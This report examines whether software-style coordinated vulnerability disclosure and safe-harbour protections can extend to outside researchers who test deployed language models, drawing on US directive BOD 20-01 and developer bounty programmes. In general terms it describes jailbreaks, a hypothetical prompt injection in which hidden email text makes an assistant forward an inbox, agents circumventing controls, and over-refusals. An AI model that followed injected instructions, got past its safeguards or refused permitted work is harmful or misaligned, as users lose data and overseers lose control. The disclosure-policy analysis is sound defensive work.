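# Safe-harbour vulnerability disclosure for outside researchers testing deployed AI models

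## Background: software disclosure and deployed language models

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement in which an organisation tells outsiders which of its systems they may test for security weaknesses, how to report what they find, and what they can expect in return. It normally includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Many software companies publish such policies, and since 2020 a federal directive has required US civilian agencies to do so.

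Outsiders also report problems to the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These problems include ways around the safeguards, dangerous answers, and automated assistants doing things their users never asked for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these companies protect good-faith researchers much as software firms do. Whether the rest of the software industry's disclosure practices can also apply to language models depends on how those practices work and on what a deployed model is made of.

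### The life of a software flaw

In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to compromise a system, its data or its users. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2020, uses "disclosure" to mean telling someone about a vulnerability they did not already know about. In this sense, a private email to the company that wrote the software is a disclosure, and publication is a later stage.

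In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells a web-server program that sends browsers the pages they request from one public folder. A researcher notices that writing a web address in an unusual way makes the program return a file from outside that folder, the one containing customers' passwords. She tries it once on the firm's own website, sees that it works, and stops.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides what happens to such a bug into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and software companies. Our researcher has discovered the bug and now reports it to the firm (the vendor), giving the version of the program, the address she typed and what came back. The vendor should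 answer quickly, for example within two to three business days, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British cyber-security bodies. The agencies also advise vendors to keep such reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or let them leak.

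The vendor then triages the report, which means checking whether it is valid, judging its severity and deciding who must act. An analyst types the same address into the vendor's own copy of the program and gets the password file, so the report is valid. Anyone on the internet could do the same without logging in, so the report gets top priority. A programmer adds a few lines that reject any address leading outside the public folder, and the vendor sends the corrected version to the researcher, who confirms that the trick no longer works. The programmer then looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.

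The vendor and researcher publish an advisory on an agreed date. It gives the affected versions, the fix and a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a publicly known vulnerability. The bug remains on every machine running the old version until the machine's operator (the deployer) installs the new one. CERT/CC and the government agencies both discourage silent fixes, where a vendor corrects a bug without mentioning it, because deployers often don't update when they see no reason to.

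If the faulty code came from a component that other vendors also use, the researcher may bring in a coordinator, which passes the report to every affected party. CISA acts as a coordinator and explains in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* that it aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the reporter. The whole procedure is called coordinated disclosure. Those who can fix a flaw learn of it first, and the public learns of it after an agreed notice period.

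### Why neither silence nor immediate publication lasted

In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) recalled that in the early years of networks, people who found a bug quietly told the vendor. After CERT was founded in 1988, it became the clearing house for bug reports. It verified them, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Because the details stayed secret until then, vendors had little reason to produce a fix, and many bugs went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

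Keeping a flaw secret also relied on the doubtful assumption that nobody else knew about it. According to an article in the magazine of USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and attackers sometimes have a working exploit for months or years before the vendor learns of the flaw.

Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, posting complete details of vulnerabilities, often with demonstration code, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Vendors then hurried to fix the flaws because customers and journalists were reading the posts, but attackers were reading them too. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed several malicious programs, including Code Red and Nimda, that appeared after researchers had shown how the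 underlying bugs worked.

Schneier's framing of the dispute, still in use, plots the danger from a single bug against time. Danger rises as more people learn of the bug, jumps when somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can run, and falls when the vendor releases a patch, though never to zero, because many operators don't install it. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Advocates of secrecy want to shrink it by limiting how many people know about the bug, while advocates of publication want to shrink it by making the vendor patch it sooner.

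Schneier favoured publishing vulnerabilities, but thought researchers should first give the vendor a few weeks' warning and then keep to the date they had set. He thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and he opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control. By then CERT was giving vendors 45 days and Microsoft was proposing 30.

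Coordinated disclosure was the compromise that came out of this dispute, and it depends on the threat of publication. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that vendors act on a private report only because the bug will be published if they don't. He writes the history as a participant who took a side, and he offers cases but no measurements. Measurements would be hard to get, since data on what happens to undisclosed bugs are understandably scarce, as CERT/CC observes in *Disclosure Choices*. The reasoning has still held up well enough that government agencies repeat it. In their 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the bug independently, and that a secret is more likely to leak when many parties know it.

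A researcher can also disclose only part of what they know. CERT/CC describes limited disclosure, in which the public learns enough to protect itself while the working exploit stays private.

### Permission and payment

A disclosure policy gives permission and sets out a process, and it need not involve money. People often confuse it with a bug bounty, a scheme under which an organisation pays for valid reports of certain kinds of vulnerability.

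In the web-server case, the policy affects whether the firm might sue the researcher over the request that returned the password file, while the bounty determines only whether she is paid. Under the sample wording from CISA and its partners, the supplier treats good-faith research as authorised and promises not to "recommend or pursue legal action".

Permission affects whether and how people report vulnerabilities. In its 2020 directive, CISA described how some reporters give up because they cannot find where to send a report, others publish to force a fix after hearing nothing back, and others keep quiet because they fear prosecution. Bounties can attract people who would not otherwise have looked, but CISA noted that they can also bring in more low-quality reports, and some are open only to selected researchers. The directive required agencies to have disclosure policies but left bounties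 optional. A bounty can hinder disclosure if its terms bind the finder to secrecy, and the 2026 guidance tells suppliers to check for such terms.

### What a deployed language model consists of

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer (here, the company that trains a model and runs or releases it) sets these by training the model. A computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, so programmers don't write separate code for each refusal.

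A chatbot user interacts with a system that includes more than the model's weights. Before the user's message, the model receives system instructions, in which the developer, or a business that has built a service on the model, sets the assistant's role and limits. Separate models called safeguard classifiers screen the inputs and outputs and block those they classify as prohibited. Many products also give the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and permissions that determine which files it can open or whether it can spend money. Through account enforcement, the developer watches for misuse and can restrict or suspend the customer.

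A current example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes training the model to refuse some requests, running classifiers around it, and later detecting and disrupting abusive users. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Other classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they pause a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before it continues, while a task run through the programming interface that businesses use stops. Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), it is meant to limit the impact when any one safeguard fails.

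The layers in a deployed system make it harder for outside researchers to trace a behaviour to its source. Longpre and colleagues note that when a commercial system declines a request, a researcher can rarely tell whether a filter caught the input, the model itself abstained, or the user interface cut off the reply. Similarly, when a harmful answer gets through, the researcher can report what the product did but often cannot say which part failed.

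Some vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems are ordinary software flaws. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems are models inside many layers of conventional code, and that attackers target the weakest part. If a chatbot's website exposed its password file, as the invented web server did, the existing disclosure procedure would apply unchanged.

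### What outsiders find

The best-known kind of report concerns jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and produce something the developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which work on few prohibited topics, to universal ones, which work across most of them. Success is usually a matter of degree. On OpenAI's own cyber-security jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve.

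A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around a model's safeguards. The user is instead the victim in a prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to read and follow. Models with tools can also do damage without being attacked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls among the behaviours the company tests for. Researchers have found models that leak private information, libel people or give instructions for self-harm. Longpre and Appel add bad mental-health advice and non-consensual sexual images in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

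Many problems in deployed language models fall outside the term "vulnerability". When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, for example, there may be no attacker and no compromised system. The broader term "flaw" covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy breach. Which flaws should be reportable is disputed.

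Safeguards can also block harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and that it expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

### Invited and uninvited testers

Developers test their own models before release and often pay or invite others to help. Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by their independence from the developer: first-party testing is done in-house, second-party testing is done under contract, and third-party testing is done by people with no contractual relationship to the developer.

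An invited tester works with the developer's knowledge and can catch a problem before it reaches the public. But the developer chooses the testers, and Longpre and colleagues argue that this creates conflicts of interest and favours people with connections. Their evidence of favouritism is anecdotal, drawn from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They also argue that even a good in-house team may not be as diverse as the people who use the company's products, a claim that needs less support.

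This report concerns uninvited researchers who test a model after release. Such work is usually called third-party red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing of a released model by people outside the developer, with or without its consent. In security, a red team has authority to imitate an attacker, but an outsider testing a chatbot may have no such authority and may be breaking the terms of service. The outsider also needs an account, which the developer can close. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked for two protections. A legal safe harbour would shield good-faith research from legal action, and what they call a technical safe harbour, or account safe harbour, would shield the researcher from suspension. In a companion post with the same title, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues concede the main difficulty, which is telling legitimate researchers from malicious users, since both may send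 the same prompts.

### The transfer argument

Longpre and Appel want AI developers to adopt most of the software disclosure system: standard report forms, safe harbour, bounties that cover more than security, and a new centre to route reports to every company affected. Sinha and colleagues oppose separate institutions for AI and would extend existing cyber-security ones. They disagree about who should run the system, but both groups expect software disclosure practice to be useful for AI, an expectation based on five premises.

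1. Developers and researchers can define flaws clearly enough for a researcher to know what to report.
2. A developer can authorise good-faith testing without also excusing people who simply want the prohibited output.
3. Someone can triage the reports, which includes reproducing the behaviour and finding out whose job it is to act.
4. A fix exists, either as remediation (removing the flaw, or reducing it to a level accepted as resolved) or at least as mitigation (making it harder to exploit while the cause remains).
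5. A clock can run on that fix, so that researcher and developer can agree when to publish.

All five hold easily for the web server. The leaked password file was plainly a flaw, a single request demonstrated it, an analyst reproduced it in a minute, a few lines of code fixed it, and a month would have been ample notice.

The fourth premise looks weakest for language models. Sinha and colleagues say that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. One example is the subtly altered image that fools an image classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. They add that software has such cases too, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Spectre has no general patch, so the industry blocks particular exploits and makes attacks harder. Disclosure practice could therefore still apply to models whose flaws can't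 be fully fixed, though a researcher would be unsure what the notice period is meant to allow time for.

If the first three premises held and the last two failed, a policy could still protect researchers and give developers information they lack. But it would lose the deadline that, according to Schneier, made software vendors act.

All five concern whether the arrangement would work if a developer adopted it. None gives a developer a reason to adopt it or prevents the developer from narrowing its policy later. The US directive binds federal agencies but not private AI companies, which leaves open who could make such policies compulsory for those companies.

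## What the US federal directive on vulnerability disclosure requires

Binding Operational Directive 20-01 (BOD 20-01), which CISA issued on 2 September 2020, requires each US federal civilian agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and set up procedures for handling the reports it receives. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CISA had released a draft for public comment in December 2019 and adopted many of the suggestions (CISA, 2020). The White House budget office issued a companion memorandum on the same day as the final directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020). Because agencies must comply with the directive, its text shows what the government considered the minimum for a disclosure policy.

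### What an agency must publish

Agencies had 30 days to list a security contact for every .gov domain they owned and to make sure someone competent read the messages. They had 180 days, until 1 March 2021, to publish a policy at a standard address on their main website.

The policy must set out its scope, the permitted tests and the reporting instructions. It must also state that reporters may remain anonymous and tell them when to expect a reply. The agency must promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over research that it concludes was a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and must treat that research as authorised.

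Agencies can copy most of the wording from CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*. The template also commits the agency to making its authorisation known if a third party takes legal action against a researcher who followed the policy. In return, researchers may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm that a flaw exists, and must stop as soon as they confirm it or come across sensitive data. They may not flood a system with traffic until it fails, or trick staff with phishing emails. The researcher in the web-server example, who requested one file and stopped, would have followed these rules.

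An agency's first policy needed to cover only one live system, but the agency had to add at least one more by 1 June 2021 and another every 90 days after that. By 2 September 2022 the policy had to cover all of the agency's internet-accessible systems, including any that staff had exposed by mistake. CISA warns agencies against removing systems from scope, since researchers may not notice the change and could then fear prosecution for tests that the agency used to allow.

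The directive also restricts what an agency can ask of researchers:

- It may not require them to identify themselves.
- It may not limit testing to people it has vetted, or to US citizens. CISA's reasoning is that attackers can already reach any public system, so the agency should treat everyone the same.
- It may not stop them from telling others what they found, although it can ask them to wait for a reasonable, limited time while it responds.
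- It may not submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for its own use.

An AI developer that protected only researchers it had approved, or that allowed publication only with its consent, would fall short of this minimum.

### How the directive defines good faith

CISA defines good-faith research as research done "with the intent to follow an agency's VDP without malicious motive". The agency can judge intent from what a person did, what they said and what resulted. The researcher should access the system only to investigate a flaw, report it as the policy asks, and try not to invade anyone's privacy or damage property. A prompt, factual report suggests good faith, but a researcher who finds nothing can also have acted in good faith.

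A researcher who is testing a permitted website and accidentally finds data from a system outside the policy can still report it, but deliberately testing an excluded system does not count as good faith. The agency decides in each case whether the researcher acted in good faith, so the protection depends partly on the fairness of the same organisation that might otherwise take the researcher to court.

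CISA does not expect agencies to distinguish researchers from attackers while an apparent attack is under way. It advises them to defend their systems as usual and compare the suspicious traffic with incoming reports afterwards. An agency's defences may therefore block a researcher even though the agency has promised not to pursue her legally. The directive offers a legal safe harbour but has no equivalent of the account safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want from AI developers. This matters little for a public website, because a blocked researcher can usually still report what she has found, but someone testing a commercial language model cannot continue without an account.

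### Target times for fixes

BOD 20-01 requires each agency to set its own target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, but it sets no deadline for fixing the reported vulnerabilities. CISA recommends acknowledging a report within three business days, assessing it within seven days and resolving it within 90 days, all counted from receipt of the report. It adds that these targets "are not vulnerability resolution deadlines" and that complicated cases may take longer.

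Ninety days is also roughly the longest an agency can ask a researcher to stay silent. CISA says that many researchers consider it appropriate to publish 45 to 90 days after first contact, and that asking them to wait more than 90 days starts to become unreasonable. After that, the researcher can publish even if the agency has not fixed the flaw. The prospect of publication is therefore still the main pressure to fix flaws, as it was in Schneier's account of the software industry.

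The government adds some pressure by making agencies report on their own performance. Each quarter they must send CISA:

- the number of reports they received, and how many were valid;
- the number of valid reports still open, their median age, and how many are more than 90 days old;
- the number of all reports older than 90 days at each priority level, and the median age of those reports;
- the median times to reply to a researcher, to validate a report, and to fix or mitigate a valid one.

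An agency can leave flaws open for a year without missing any deadline in the directive, but CISA can see the delay in these figures. CISA also scans agency websites for the policy page and may email the security contacts to check that someone answers. It "may take actions for non-compliance", but the directive does not specify which actions.

CISA explains why it put communication ahead of fixed dates by citing *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a report on a survey organised through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. More than nine in ten of the researchers who responded wanted some deadline for a fix, but only 18% of those who expected a timeline thought vendors should keep to it regardless of the particular bug's circumstances.

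The survey covered 414 researchers and 285 vendors, according to NTIA's summary sheet, *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (2016). Of the researchers, 60% worried that disclosure might lead to legal action. About 70% expected the vendor to engage with them and only 15% expected a reward, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers expect replies, not rewards, for finding bugs*. Researchers who went public on their own most often did so because they were frustrated by poor communication.

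These are stated attitudes from ten years ago, and they concern software. They still suggest that researchers might accept a slow or uncertain fix if the organisation explained the delay. That would help an AI developer that can't predict how long changing its model will take.

### Where the fixed deadlines come from

Other directives set fixed deadlines for federal agencies to fix some flaws. CISA regularly scans agencies' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, a service it calls Cyber Hygiene scanning. BOD 19-02, the successor to CISA's *BOD 15-01* (2015), gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical in these scans and 30 days for those rated high.

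The 15- and 30-day deadlines for fixing flaws generally did not apply to reports from outsiders. They applied only if CISA's scans had found the same flaw and rated it critical or high. CISA explained that a flaw reported under a disclosure policy often has no CVE identifier and no defined severity rating, and that installing a patch may not be enough to fix it.

In November 2021 CISA (2021) issued BOD 22-01, which created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers are already using. Agencies had to fix each listed flaw by a set deadline. The directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

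On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which revoked and replaced both directives, as described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. BOD 26-04 did not revoke BOD 20-01.

How long an agency has to fix a flaw now depends on four factors: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. If a flaw is in the worst category on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* also reports that the three-day limit requires all four, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026)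 reported that three of the four would be enough. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. At one agency that CISA examined, about 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and about 60% could wait.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued, to start meeting the new limits, so there is no record yet of how well they comply. Earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

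Figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which CyberScoop quotes from a CISA blog post, partly support his doubt. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. But these figures cover organisations in general, not only the federal agencies bound by CISA's deadlines.

The short deadlines are for installing security updates, which the vendor has usually already written. A new jailbreak is closer to the outsiders' reports that BOD 19-02 generally left out, because it may have no CVE identifier, agreed severity rating or patch. For such reports, the federal government set only targets, so BOD 20-01 is not a precedent for requiring AI developers to fix reported jailbreaks by a fixed date.

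### Who handles a report

The directive does not send reports to a central office for triage. CISA advises large agencies to let their units run their own policies and to "optimize for closeness to the system owner, rather than agency-wide visibility". The people who run a system are usually best placed to check a report about it and fix the problem. Handling reports locally also means fewer people see the details.

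CISA has a limited role. Agencies must tell it immediately about any newly discovered flaw in commercial software that probably affects other organisations, and it will help them reach the vendor. If a researcher sends CISA a report about another agency's system, CISA refers the researcher to that agency's policy. Researchers can turn to CISA as a last resort if they can't find a contact or they get no answer.

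In July 2021, CISA opened the Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform, a shared website through which agencies can choose to receive their reports (CISA, 2021). This separate service is probably why triage seems centralised. Staff at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, check each submission, give it a priority and correspond with the researcher. They pass valid reports to the agency, which remains responsible for confirming them and fixing the vulnerabilities. The platform also compiles the quarterly figures. Each agency sees only the reports about its own systems, according to CISA (2025).

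It is unclear whether the platform is still running, or whether CISA has renewed or replaced its contract. CISA offered the platform free through February 2025, and its service page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Platform*, still presented it as a working service in May 2025. According to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*, the 2021 contract ran for one year with an option to extend it by up to four more, so it would have ended in 2026 at the latest.

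In 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber-security that is separate from BOD 20-01 and more centralised. It has already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from across industries, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### What the shared platform received

The best public figures on results come from CISA's VDP Platform, so they exclude agencies that didn't join it. The *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) covers the platform's launch through the end of 2022. The Record published the totals for 2023.

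| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency programmes taking part | 40 | 51 |
| Submissions | 4,091 | 7,058 |
| Valid reports | 1,330 (33%) | 1,094 (15%) |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 1,119 | 872 |

Agencies fixed 84% of the valid reports from the first period, taking 38 days on average, well within the recommended 90. But the average doesn't show whether a few repairs were very slow, and it presumably excludes the 211 valid reports that agencies had not yet fixed. The directive calls for agencies to report a median, which would better reflect the typical case, but CISA's annual report gives only the average.

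The policies brought in reports of flaws that agencies had missed, and triage staff found that some described known exploited vulnerabilities on federal systems that existing scanning tools had not identified. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 250 critical vulnerabilities were identified through the platform in 2023, 130% more than in 2022. CISA estimates that a single full data breach might have cost the government $4.35 million, but nobody knows how many of the 1,119 repaired flaws would have led to one, so the estimate is little help in working out what the platform saved.

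Most submissions were not valid, and the valid share fell by about half in 2023. In the quarter after joining the platform, agencies received an average of 67 more reports than in the quarter before, but only 15 of the additional reports were valid. The Department of Labor told CISA that its policy had attracted hardly any researchers before the department joined the platform. A policy may therefore have little effect until researchers notice it, and someone then has to read many invalid reports.

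The Department of Homeland Security had a different experience with "Hack DHS", a bounty it ran on the same platform. It invited 726 researchers, who found 235 vulnerabilities, 40 of them critical, and it paid out $329,900. Few of the reports needed filtering out. The department both selected and paid these researchers, so the result doesn't show whether selection or payment improved the quality. It does suggest that the ban on vetting, which keeps the protection open to everyone, adds triage work.

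An AI developer could also receive many weak reports, and each might take longer to check than a report about a website. Unlike a single AI developer, CISA could spread the cost of a triage team over dozens of agencies.

### Systems that an agency uses but does not control

BOD 20-01 binds agencies as the owners of systems. Agencies also use company-owned cloud services and other products, but the directive gives agencies no authority to make those companies adopt a disclosure policy. CISA suggests that an agency ask who would have to fix a vulnerability in a system. If its own staff would, the system probably belongs in its policy. If a vendor would, the agency must confirm that the vendor permits testing before including the system, and must leave it out if the vendor refuses.

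Suppose an agency's website has a chatbot that runs on a commercial language model. The agency can authorise people to test the web page, and probably the chatbot's connection to the agency's records. It can't authorise them to test the model or the developer's safeguard classifiers unless the developer agrees. A researcher who found a jailbreak in the model or classifiers would have to look for protection in the developer's policy, if the developer had one.

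CISA relies on persuasion with private companies. When it published its 2026 guidance for suppliers, a senior official said only that the agency "encourages" them to set up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

The government has more influence over companies that want its business. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making new rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities mandatory for its cloud suppliers by 7 December 2026. The rules are meant to match BOD 26-04, the directive on patching, not the directive that protects researchers.

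## What counts as a reportable flaw in a language model

CISA could tell federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports without listing every kind of vulnerability, because security specialists broadly agree on what a vulnerability is. There is no such agreement about flaws in language models. Unless a developer says which behaviours it wants reported, some people will send it screenshots of a chatbot swearing, and others will keep quiet about something dangerous.

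### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's email and can also send messages. That combination is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm even if everything works as designed. A researcher who finds that hidden text in an incoming email can make the assistant forward the whole inbox to a stranger has found a vulnerability. If a criminal exploits it against a real customer, that is an incident. If the assistant tells someone to double a dose of medicine when the company's policy forbids medical advice, that is also a flaw, but not a vulnerability.

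Software disclosure policies mostly cover vulnerabilities. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component. The forwarded inbox is a clear breach of confidentiality. The medical advice doesn't meet the definition, because no data leaked, nobody tampered with the system and it kept running.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted only two CVE entries for weaknesses in machine-learning systems themselves, not in the ordinary software around them. When a security firm found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw got no CVE identifier. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a newer reporting system for AI flaws, repeats that the existing infrastructure lacks precedents for many such cases. It cites Cattell and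 colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence.

### Why a jailbreak fits the security definition badly

In the web-server example, the programmer meant the server to return files only from one folder, so returning a file from anywhere else proved that something was wrong. A language model has no boundary that exact, because it has to generalise from its training to requests that nobody anticipated. Cattell and colleagues observe that such models don't have distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

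People can disagree about whether the same output shows that anything went wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reportedly refused to review some insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The White House treated this as a jailbreak, while the security specialist Katie Moussouris called it "the model working as intended" (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

A model's output also varies between runs because the model normally picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that produces a prohibited answer once may produce a refusal the next time. Users already expect some errors from machine learning. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get any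 email past the filter. But some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are unacceptable even once.

The harm from a jailbreak depends on the topic and on who is asking. An explanation of how to exploit a bug helps both defenders and attackers, but may give neither anything new if it is already on the web. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded potentially harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. Anthropic's draft severity framework for cyber jailbreaks takes a similar approach. According to SecurityBrief UK, help with finding a particular bug would have counted as a major gain for attackers before the bug became public, but counts as no gain now that ordinary scanners can find it. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without any change to the model. The severity of a software bug also changes when somebody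 publishes an exploit, but the bug still counts as a flaw.

### The case for accepting more than security flaws

Cattell and colleagues want developers to write the missing specification. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". Each developer would set out that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. In one of their sample statements, the developer promises images that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. In another, the developer promises that a malware detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten.

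A researcher who has the second promise in writing knows what would count as a flaw. A single missed file doesn't prove one, because the developer has said to expect some misses, but missing three files in ten in a fair sample does. A false refusal could also be reportable under this definition if the card promised help with the kind of work the model refused.

The researcher would submit her prompts, the outputs they produced and an argument that these breach the model card. The developer would check that the evidence shows what she claims, then decide whether the behaviour falls within scope. It could reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because her prompts were unrepresentative. She could then appeal to an independent panel, which could ask to see the developer's data in confidence. Cattell and colleagues consider the panel essential because often only the developer can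 verify the claim. They also argue that in disputes about political bias, wrongly accepting a report damages public trust as surely as wrongly rejecting one.

A weakness of Cattell and colleagues' proposal is that the developer writes the model card, which sets what is in scope. The developer may exclude known problems that it has no intention or ability to resolve within a year, and one of the sample exclusions reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A developer could describe all jailbreaks as a known, unsolved problem and owe nothing to the researchers who report them. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whatever the card said, but they don't say how many people would be enough. They planned to try the whole procedure at the DEF CON hacker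 conference in 2024, but the paper came before the event and has no results from it.

### The case for a narrow scope

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written in 2024, gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of a reward programme:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same one, and Google pays only the first person to report a bug.
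- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

Duplicate reports are a good reason not to pay for jailbreaks, but a developer that accepts reports without paying for them doesn't have to decide who came first. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when someone obtains weapons instructions, which endanger people outside the conversation. The possibility of endless jailbreaks is a more serious objection, but it concerns whether a complete fix exists, which is the fourth premise. Software companies accept bug reports even though they don't expect to find every bug.

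Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, set out but do not fully endorse a broader argument that security teams should judge AI products by the same outcomes as other products. If a flaw leaks customer data, the company should fix it whether the attacker manipulated a database or a language model. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so the expectation that a model will prevent harmful uses is new, and on this view failures to meet it do not belong in a vulnerability programme. This gives researchers clear rules, but they would have to report the most worrying jailbreaks elsewhere.

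Excluding content-related flaws from a reward programme matters less if researchers can report them elsewhere. When Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025, it said that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and directed people to the reporting tools inside its products (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying those tools in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe the method behind a bad answer, which a developer would need to know to block it.

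Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about what he describes as a universal jailbreak, with evidence of chemical-weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. That is one person's account of one report, but anyone can repeat the test of Google's buttons.

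### What developers accept now

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of:

- outsiders' text that hijacks a user's AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser;
- other agent actions that could plausibly cause material harm;
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about the model's reasoning;
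- ways of evading account restrictions, suspensions and automation controls.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme. It may still reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Whether a flaw qualifies therefore depends partly on how it could be fixed, which a researcher outside the company is badly placed to judge.

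For some harms, OpenAI runs private programmes with much tighter rules. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants had to find one prompt that would make the model answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. OpenAI has since turned a later campaign into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Only GPT-5.6 remained in scope after 27 July 2026, though OpenAI says it will apply the programme to its frontier models from that version onwards.

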